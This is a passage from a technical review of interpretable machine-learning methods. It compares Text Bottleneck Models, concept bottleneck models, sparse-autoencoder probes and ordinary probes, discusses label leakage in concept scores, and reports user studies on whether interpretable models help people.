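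2. GPT-4 answers the question for each training text and quotes the passage that supports its answer. A program turns the answers into numbers, usually +1, −1 or 0.
3. The program refits a linear formula to all the answers.
4. It keeps the new concept if the formula improves by more than a set margin on 100 training texts.

After 30 rounds the formula has at most 30 concepts.

Here is an invented example. A customer gives a restaurant three stars and writes, "The pasta was superb and our waiter was charming, but we waited an hour and there were only four dishes to choose from." After two rounds, the formula is

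stars = 2.9 + 1.0 × food quality + 0.6 × service

Both answers are +1, so the formula predicts 4.5 stars. A second customer praises the food and the staff, adds that dinner arrived within minutes, and gives five stars. That review also gets 4.5. No formula can separate two reviews with identical answers, so this is information loss. Shown this pair, the language model proposes "waiting time", and a later round adds "menu variety". The refitted formula scores the first review as follows:

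| Concept | Evidence in the review | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food quality | superb pasta | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Service | charming waiter | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Waiting time | an hour | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Menu variety | four dishes | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

With the baseline of 2.9, the prediction is 3.2 stars. The second review doesn't mention the menu, and its predicted rating is 2.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 4.9 stars.

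The formula depends on the answers being right. If the language model treats the long wait as bad service and answers −1 for service too, the prediction falls to 2.2. A reader can spot that mistake by comparing the answer with the quoted passage.

### Where Text Bottleneck Models kept up and where they didn't

Ludan and colleagues tested TBMs on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 training texts and 250 test texts each. The table shows seven of these datasets. The first two rows give mean squared error, where lower is better, and the rest give the percentage of correct answers.

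| Task | TBM | GPT-4, up to ten examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, stars | 0.467 | 0.412 | 0.400 | 0.539 | 1.380 |
| CEBaB restaurant reviews, stars | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 1.173 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 64.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 51.2 | 36.8 |
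| News topics | 86.0 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 71.6 |
| Patent categories | 46.4 | 47.4 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 28.2 |
| Fake news | 75.5 | 84.2 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 41.9 |

On Yelp, the TBM's typical error is 0.68 stars, close to the best black box's 0.63 and well below the 1.17 of naive Bayes, the readable alternative. DeBERTa is a weaker comparison here than usual because 250 texts are very few for fine-tuning.

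Part of the success on Yelp came from the concept "customer recommendation", which is almost the same as the star rating being predicted. The error fell sharply when GPT-4 proposed it. Ludan and colleagues themselves rated the concepts for six datasets and judged that about 15% amounted to doing the task directly, 25% repeated another concept, and only 1% were irrelevant.

Fake news is the TBM's worst case, 19.5 points behind fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that concepts interact there, since whether a claim is factual, for example, can depend on when someone made it. A weighted sum can't express that, so this would be form loss. GPT-4's answers to the concept questions were also poor. For the median concept, they matched crowd workers' answers in only 55% of cases on fake news, compared with 89% on restaurant reviews. For one concept about fact-checking, GPT-4 reported on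 whether the facts held up, although it had no outside source to check them against.

On the sentence task, several concepts concerned only one of the two sentences, such as whether the second sentence was true in general. Researchers already knew that models can use such shortcuts on this dataset. As with the asthma rule, reading the model revealed a problem that could not be seen from its accuracy.

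Linguists can also design concepts for that kind of task. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, fitted a logistic regression to 17 features, including whether the second sentence uses a more general word ("person" for "woman"). The regression was 96% accurate on sentence pairs that either agree or contradict each other, compared with 98% for the neural network RoBERTa. Its accuracy fell to 83% when the task also included pairs that do neither. Some of the 17 features measure information flow between word representations, which few readers could check by hand.

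### Concept scores that already contain the answer

TBMs are expensive because GPT-4 has to answer every question for every text. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises this expense and the small datasets used to test TBMs. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated that labelling one collection of 560,000 texts with 476 concepts would take about 267 million calls to a language model.

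Their own method, CB-LLM, avoids those calls. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category, such as typical features of a negative review. A smaller model then measures how similar each text is to each concept. RoBERTa learns to reproduce these similarity scores, and a sparse linear formula predicts the category from RoBERTa's scores.

| Percentage correct | Film reviews | Yelp, positive or negative | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
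|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The correction cuts the average gap from 3.8 points to 0.2, and Sun and colleagues present the result as interpretability without loss of performance. But the correction works by using the true label:

corrected score = similarity, if it is positive and the concept came from the list for the text's true category; otherwise 0

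Suppose a positive review complains about slow service. "Slow service" came from the list for negative reviews, so the review's training score for that concept is set to 0, and RoBERTa learns to ignore such complaints in positive reviews. The score then partly measures whether the review is negative. This is leakage, as in the bird models, but here it was deliberately built into the training data.

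Sun and colleagues checked the concept names by asking people to rate how well each concept fitted the texts that activated it most strongly. That test can't detect this problem, because the missing complaints are all in positive reviews, while the strongest examples of "slow service" would be negative reviews that do complain about it.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives an extreme example from an image model that also used the true category when labelling concepts. The researchers replaced every concept name with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza". In the examples they show, the model still identified the bird correctly from one or two of these concepts.

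### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) keeps the TBM's loop but uses only ten yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers in a single call. After each round, the model that writes the questions gets feedback on which ones helped and which categories the formula confused. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and answered the questions, and it also classified the same texts directly as the black box. The table shows the percentage correct.

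| Task | Logistic regression on words | First ten questions | Ten questions after the search | Claude Haiku 4.5 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Seven emotions in online comments | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Loan default | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The readable model's large lead on the loan data was over a poor black box, which had no labelled examples to learn from and called about 81% of applicants risky when half of them were. On data from the same FICO competition described earlier, plain logistic regression on the original columns reached 73.1%, though with many more training rows. The search found questions about thresholds, such as whether a person uses more than 40% of their available revolving credit. A spreadsheet can check these exactly, so using a language model to answer them only adds a chance of error.

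The lead on emotions is about two comments in each test set of 100, less than the variation between test sets. Butler and colleagues say that yes-or-no answers are too coarse for fine distinctions like these. The readable model is 8.4 points behind on news topics. Butler and colleagues point out that the topic names are self-explanatory, so the language model doesn't need separate questions.

All three studies use the news collection, and the gap there shrinks as the number of concepts grows. It is 8.4 points with ten yes-or-no questions, about 5 with a TBM's 30 or fewer concepts, and 0.6 with CB-LLM's 216 corrected scores. The studies differ in other ways, especially in the amount of training data, but the order fits the idea that short lists of concepts leave out useful information.

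Two other studies give more direct evidence of missing concepts. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues had a language model judge how well adjectives chosen by social scientists described online comments. A small classifier used those judgements to recognise hate speech and replies that oppose it. It beat the latest published results on four of five datasets, but adding a neural network's representation of the text improved performance by a further 1.8% on average. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), ten features written by a language model often ranked above the best hand-made ones. Adding plain word weights still raised the score from 0.837 to 0.845 on one dataset and from 0.932 to 0.960 on another.

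Researchers have also tried to find better concepts. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Bhan, Choho and colleagues, adds concepts until the set is complete, and uses a small language model to keep costs down. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare texts in pairs and give reasons for preferring one, and a statistical model identifies which reasons matter. This method recovered the relevant features better than asking a language model for them directly, and matched the accuracy of established methods. For star ratings, *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses* (2026) groups words into topics and fits the topics to the ratings at the same time, which doesn't require a language model.

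Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, reverse the order. Their network first learns a small set of unnamed scores that help with the task, and a language model names them afterwards. The network performs close to an ordinary one on toxic comments but worse on emotions, mainly the rare ones. To check that the scores matter, Ranjbar and colleagues switch off the ones that contribute most to a prediction and compare the effect with switching off random ones. This test shows whether a prediction uses a score, but it doesn't check whether the score's name is right.

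### Concepts for pictures

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to image classification in *Language in a Bottle*, a year before TBMs. They asked GPT-3 for factual sentences about each category, then used CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, to score how well each sentence fits an image. They reported accuracy similar to that of black-box models.

A language model that never sees the pictures can propose strange concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the concepts for birds, along with many descriptions of birdsong, which photographs can't show. These concepts remained after the usual automatic filtering. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes typical filters, which remove long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too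 similar to a category name. They cut the average number of concepts per category from 26 to 17, but they don't check whether a concept is visible.

Concept lists that don't depend on the task can work better. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a predefined list gave 2.3 to 2.9 points more accuracy than concepts from a language model, across four networks.

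Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, drop the concept list. A model writes a caption for each image, and a text classifier receives only the caption. They call this free of leakage by construction, since only readable text reaches the classifier. Still, a caption might name the species. The concepts also come from analysing the classifier after training, so they are a post-hoc explanation.

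### Scores that don't measure what they name

Nonsense concepts can support accurate predictions even without help from the true labels. The earlier Roman-law experiment showed this for models with two linear steps. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain how few nonsense scores are enough. They studied models that keep an existing image network fixed and compute concept scores from its internal description of the image, a list of numbers *a*.

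Suppose a contains 512 numbers but varies in only 50 independent directions. Then a = Uz, where z holds 50 numbers. If P is a matrix of random weights, the scores c = Pa are meaningless, but with at least 50 of them the final step can recover the whole description:

a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. The final step can then classify the image just as the original network would. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random scores.

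The researchers then measured the concepts themselves, using artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. For each model, they compared a final step learned from the model's own concept scores with the correct rule for turning true concepts into one of 36 categories.

| Training labels for the concepts | Concepts right | Categories right, learned final step | Categories right, correct rule |
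|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on a different kind of picture | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned final step was almost perfect in every row, whatever the scores measured. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than guessing, so the learned step must have been using information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after. These figures are probably worse than they would be on photographs, because the detector was trained on natural images and often failed to recognise plain shapes on a white background.

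The second row shows that random mistakes in the labels do little harm, since they average out during training. Systematic mistakes remain. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever there is water, so that the concept score is trained to detect water instead of boats.

A language model can make a similar mistake with reviews. It might answer that the service was good whenever a review is enthusiastic, even if the review never mentions the staff. The "service" answer would then help to predict the rating, and a restaurant owner would conclude from its weight that they should hire better waiters, even though the customers were happy about the food. Random mistakes also matter more in a TBM than in these image models, because the formula uses each answer directly and no second network averages them out.

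A TBM is better protected in one respect, because its 30 or fewer answers, each with only a few possible values, can't encode a network's whole internal description. The argument from random scores therefore doesn't apply to it in the same way. An analyst could also test for the enthusiasm problem by deleting the sentence about the waiter and checking whether the "service" answer changes, much as Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts of birds.

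### Whether the formula is still readable

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* that a TBM only moves the black box into the language model, because nobody can read how that model gets from a review to its answers. Their alternative learns concepts as patterns of attention over words, so a reader can see which words each concept responds to. They report accuracy comparable to that of black-box models. But their method encodes text with RoBERTa, whose calculations nobody can read either.

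The objection is correct about the calculation as a whole, and a TBM isn't an interpretable predictor by the strict definition. Its final formula is still more useful than a rating and a stated reason from a language model, since the reason may have had nothing to do with the rating. In a TBM, the answers and weights fully determine the prediction, so anyone who has them can recompute it.

How much this helps depends on whether a person can check the language model's answers. In the restaurant example, anyone can see from the text that the customer waited an hour, which is easier than judging the rating the whole review implies. Checking whether a news story's claims are true is about as hard as deciding whether the story is fake, so a formula that uses the language model's answer to that question leaves the hard part of the decision inside the language model.

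## Sparse features inside language models compared with ordinary probes

A Text Bottleneck Model gets its concepts by asking a language model questions about a text. Researchers can also look for concepts in the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. For each token, every layer produces a list h of several thousand numbers. These lists carry a lot of information about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or which country a place is in.

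The usual way to extract that information is to train a probe on the numbers in h, as Saralajew and colleagues did with concept scores. A dense probe uses all of them, typically in a logistic regression. Nobody can interpret the resulting weighted sum, because a single number in h seldom means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which XNNTab applied to a network for tabular data, rewrites h as features that people may be able to name. Researchers can train an SAE on an existing language model, whereas Guide Labs built Steerling-8B's concepts in during training.

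### From activity to named features

1. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature values, z, often with more than 100,000 entries. It sets nearly all of them to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild h from the few that remain. Each feature has its own direction, a list as long as h, and the decoder computes ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small. Some versions don't fix the number of active features and penalise their activity instead.
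4. After training, another language model reads passages on which a feature is active and suggests a name for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

The first three steps use no concept labels. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to a recognisable property.

A sparse probe uses a small number, k, of these features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues chose the k features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. With k = 16, a person can read every weight next to the name of its feature.

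An SAE computes its features from h, so the features at a token can't contain information that h lacks. They could still improve predictions by reducing fitting error, since a probe should need fewer examples to weight 16 relevant features than thousands of meaningless numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAE probes to help most when the training data were poor.

### The test on 113 datasets

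They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on the texts and trained probes on its activity at the last token. As baselines, they applied five methods to the raw activity: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activity, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features.

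The main test asks whether a practitioner would gain anything by adding SAE probes to the toolkit. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with the baselines only and once with the SAE probes added:

gain = test AUC with the larger toolkit − test AUC with baselines only

The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data.

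With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was the pick on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** 20 training sets of different sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Imbalance:** a share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
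- **Distribution shift:** eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of scarcity or imbalance. The toolkit test doesn't suit the other two conditions, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activity. Logistic regression was better on average. The results were similar on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, though the researchers didn't repeat the distribution shift test on it.

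The toolkit test is slightly unfair to SAEs, because adding several probes at once makes it more likely that one is picked for scoring well by chance. But when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still did worse.

### How the early advantages disappeared

Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, on one dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each feature's highest value across the text, a method called max-pooling, instead of its value at the last token. They also max-pooled the raw activity for their baseline. This tends to work badly with raw activity because the highest value of a number with no clear meaning isn't very informative.

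Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on a random sample of 60 datasets. The share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a better way to use the whole text, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. If h(t) is the activity at token t, this probe computes

s = Σ a(t) × (v·h(t)), with a(t) proportional to exp(q·h(t))

where the weights a(t) add up to 1, and training finds the lists q and v. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, or about five datasets. Much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

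Readable features did help the researchers find faults in the data, as the asthma rule had. One feature, which responded mainly to punctuation, separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature was active on ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. The majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of that dataset's labels.

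Ordinary probes could have revealed both faults. The dense probe for ChatGPT's writing also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text. But they only checked this after they had learned from the SAE what to look for, so the named features may still have saved them some searching.

The features' labels were not always right. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, supposedly about mathematical or programming notation, sorted news stories by topic almost perfectly because it tracked their length.

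### Results in favour of SAE probes

Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features beat the model's raw activations on safety-related classification. Their SAE classifiers used every feature, pooled across the text and converted to binary values, but their baseline used only the last token's activations.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, also got better results with an SAE. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4o's activity to try to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. A probe on 1,000 max-pooled SAE features generally outperformed a probe on the raw activity at the last token, but it did worse on sentiment when there were few training examples.

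Their study has no baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. It does try to improve the dense probe in another way, by adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and probing the activity at the end of the question. This probe matched the SAE probe when training data were plentiful and did better when they were scarce. It also generalized better from English to other languages. Combining the two methods added little, which suggests that both mainly gather information from earlier in the text.

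Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) and tried to reconcile the results. The positive and negative studies differ in how they pool tokens, select features, fit the classifier and choose baselines. Pooling alone can't explain the disagreement, because Gallifant's study and the 113-dataset study both tried it. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that no experiment has yet isolated the cause, which would require changing one of these choices at a time on the same model and data. For a known prediction task, they recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe. An SAE is easier to justify when researchers want reusable features for exploring many questions.

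### Predicting when a model reports an injected thought

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses learned features for that kind of exploration. For each of 500 words, such as "bread", the researchers recorded Gemma3-27B's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. They added the resulting vector to the model's activity in a middle layer and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered yes in every trial for "garlic" but never for "silk" or "irony". It also never answered yes without an injection.

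The prediction task was to tell the 242 words that the model reported in at least 32% of trials from the other 258.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Learned features in later layers | 0.898 |
| All the numbers in the word's vector | 0.857 |
| The vector's position along one direction | 0.822 |
| How readily the vector is put into words | 0.696 |

The last predictor is a single number, the score a vector's own word would get if the model turned the vector directly into output. It could be computed for only 419 of the words. The 0.20 difference between the first and last rows shows that detection involves more than a vector's closeness to a word, but not that learned features beat a dense probe.

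The second row is closer to a dense baseline and trails by only 0.04. Even that comparison gives the learned features an advantage, because they come from layers after the injection, where the model has already processed the vector. A fairer test would use the raw activity of those same layers. The features come from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activity.

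The model built on learned features is also too large to read easily. In a companion analysis that predicted the exact detection rate, it took 4,500 learned features to reach an R² of 0.624, compared with 0.444 for the whole vector. The single direction in the third row is much easier to inspect. It seems to run from confusion and ambiguity to factual knowledge, but using it instead of the learned features lowers AUC by 0.076.

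The features were more useful for explaining the mechanism. Some of them normally push the model towards answering "no", and an injection suppresses them. Returning up to 200 of these features to their usual values during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Unlike a high AUC alone, this drop is evidence that the model uses the features.

### Auditing a forecaster of clinical trials

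In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) built a sparse logistic regression on SAE features and used it to check a black-box model. The task is to read a clinical trial's registered protocol and predict, for example, whether the trial will stop early.

1. An SAE on Llama-3.1-8B supplies 65,536 features, and a language model proposes names for 11,082 of them.
2. In a separate call, a language model sees only the name and must say which of twelve passages activate the feature. A name passes with at most one mistake, or two of the same kind, and 1,772 names did.
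3. The method records whether each verified concept is present in a protocol, and a sparse logistic regression learns from up to 6,000 past trials. For trial completion it uses 162 concepts.
4. For a new protocol, the method lists the concepts it found and how past trials with each one tended to end. The black box, a large language model called deepseek-v4-flash, reads this list before answering or uses it to revise a draft.

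The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, for the same 250 protocols per task. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Black box alone | Sparse model alone | Black box with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion | 61.0% | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Serious adverse events | 66.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Trial longer than the median | 66.0% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
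| Sample larger than the median | 57.2% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Any patient dropping out | 52.8% | 64.2% | 64.9% |

The audit raises the black box's average from 60.7% to 71.4%, but the sparse model alone reaches 69.5%. Part of the 1.9-point difference comes from choosing the best version of the audit for each task using the same test protocols. Using a single version for all tasks raised the black box's average by 9.1 points, to about 69.8%, which is nearly the same as the sparse model's.

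Trial completion is the only task on which the audited black box clearly outperforms the sparse model. When given only the sparse model's prediction, the black box reached 65.7%, so the individual lines of evidence seem to help on this task. But they can also mislead the black box. When Shen reversed the direction of every line, its accuracy fell below its unaided level on all five tasks, though the drop on the dropout task was too small to be conclusive.

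The sparse model's lead also depends on comparing it with a weaker language model. A stronger one, GPT-5.6-luna, scored 81.1% on adverse events and 77.1% on sample size without any help. The sparse model scored 75.6% and 64.0% on the full test sets, though it was still well ahead on duration and dropout.

Shen prints a complete explanation for a rectal cancer trial, in which each concept multiplies the odds that the trial will stop early:

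1.25 × 1.25 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.78 × 1.92 = 1.06

Odds of 1.06 mean a probability of 52%, so the model predicts that the trial will stop. The first five factors belong to named concepts, and the last combines 30 others that the explanation doesn't list. The five named concepts alone would give odds of 0.55 and the opposite prediction. The explanation also labels a line about limited legal capacity as "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", which a reader can at least see is wrong.

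The explanations reflect the sparse model's calculation. For trial completion, deleting the passages the sparse model cited changed its predicted probability 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages. The ratio was 1.4 for the passages that deepseek-v4-flash cited for its own unaided predictions. But in the audited system, the final answer comes from the black box, which can weigh the evidence in ways nobody can interpret.

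### Where the sparse probes lose accuracy

One possible cause is activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A dense probe can use this missing part, h − ĥ, while a sparse probe mostly can't. The usual measure of reconstruction, the share of total variance explained, can hide how much is missing. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few huge values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models along one direction. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

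The same dominant direction can make a list of important features unreliable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start. They trained no classifiers, so their study shows that activity is missing but not that a probe needs it.

Tillman and Mossing have more direct evidence. On film reviews, a probe on SAE features at the last token did worse than a dense probe. A probe on the encoder's values before it sets most of them to zero did about as well as the dense probe, so the zeroing step evidently discarded something useful. However, those earlier values are a linear function of h, so the probe on them is really another dense probe.

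Lost activity can't explain every gap, because on clinical trials Shen found no measurable loss from switching to SAE features as long as the probe could use their strengths:

| Inputs to the probe | Completion | Adverse events | Duration | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | 70.4% | 81.0% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Named SAE features, with their strengths | 69.3% | 80.3% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
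| Verified concepts, present or absent | 64.8% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 64.0% |

A second explanation is that the SAE has no single feature for the concept. It may have split the concept across several features, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it, so that the general one does not activate when it should. A concept that was rare in the SAE's training data may be missing.

A sparse feature for the phrase "living room" detected it in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. They checked the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. Removing seven less relevant features from the probe raised its AUC on the French texts by only 0.024, so the main problem was the feature itself.

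Shen provides a broader test, using 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, that experts had marked in trial protocols. Only 58 had a single SAE feature that detected them reasonably well (an F1 score above 0.5), compared with 5 for single neurons. The test can't show whether the SAE lacks the other attributes, nearly two thirds of the total, or splits each across several features.

A probe's performance also depends on how many features it may use. On almost all of the 113 datasets, AUC rose as Kantamneni and colleagues allowed more features, up to 512. There are exceptions. For example, ten features were competitive for detecting harassment in GPT-4o's activity when training data were plentiful.

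The readable version in the table's last row averages 4.8 points below the raw activity, with almost no loss on duration and a loss of 8.1 points on sample size. The limit on features is only one reason, since this probe also ignores how strongly each concept is present and reads only the first 512 tokens instead of 1,024. The more accurate probe in the middle row has named features too, but its five largest contributions make up only 2–3% of a prediction, so listing them would explain very little. In the last row's model for trial completion, the five largest make up 38%.

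## Whether people understand and use the more interpretable model better

The usual reason for choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate black box is that people can read and check its calculation. Testing whether they can requires experiments with people, because the number of terms in a formula doesn't show this. The results of these experiments are less favourable to interpretable models than one might expect.

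### Predicting what a model will do

In 2022, Bell and colleagues tested people's understanding of models for two public policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese school students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in school education for the first task and 168 who worked in property for the second.

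Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. All versions came with a list of the most important features. Participants predicted how the model would classify one student or house. When shown another, they named the feature that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

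Participants' performance did not differ significantly between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top or at the end of a branch was the most important, although the instructions indicated otherwise. The linear formula didn't help participants much in working out the prediction for a single case.

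Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models, but their evidence is limited. With about 160 answers per type of model in each field, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 10 percentage points. A teacher who knows nothing about a model can also guess that it will predict failure for a student with poor marks. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal accounted for this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by measuring how well people predicted a model's behaviour before and after they saw explanations. Bell and colleagues also didn't ask people to find a fault, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models.

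They also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. Among the quarter of houses each model ranked highest, the best black box had a precision of 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. But the best black box was XGBoost, and the participants saw a random forest, which also had a precision of 78%.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) describes an earlier and much larger set of experiments, with 3,800 participants, that compared models making identical predictions. People predicted a model's output better when they could see its workings and it had few features. However, seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This seriously weakens the case for readable models, since catching mistakes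 is one of the main reasons to want one.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to recognise the more accurate model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which user studies often produced conflicting findings about trust, understanding and how well people performed with a model's help.

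### Concepts as advice on emails and sparrows

Most people who use a model can see its output, so they need to decide whether to follow it rather than predict it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied this decision with two tasks. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

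Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four levels of help. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
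| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. On sparrows, only the two versions with concepts did significantly better than no help, but they did not do significantly better than the label alone. Showing concepts had the clearest benefit on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the model's concepts were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

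People mostly changed concepts for the right reason. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the concepts, since the people who changed them may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of people made no difference on emails. But care might matter more on an unfamiliar task where the clues are easy to see.

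They conclude that concept models help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people interact with the model. Their sparrow experiment met the first two conditions but not the third. They chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the annotations by hand, so participants didn't face the unreliable species-wide labels described earlier.

The results also depend on how often the model is right. If this share is m, and people are right in a share *a* of the cases the model gets right and *b* of those it gets wrong, then

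accuracy of people with the model = m × a + (1 − m) × b

For people who saw the email model's concepts, *a* was about 0.87 and *b* was 0.68. The researchers had set *m* at 0.80, but the email model was right 92.3% of the time on its full test set. If *m* is 0.923, the formula gives about 85%, so people would have been right more often if they had accepted every prediction. The emails in the experiment were unusually difficult, so 85% is too low, but the calculation shows how people can lower accuracy by checking a good model's predictions.

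### Few features and familiar features

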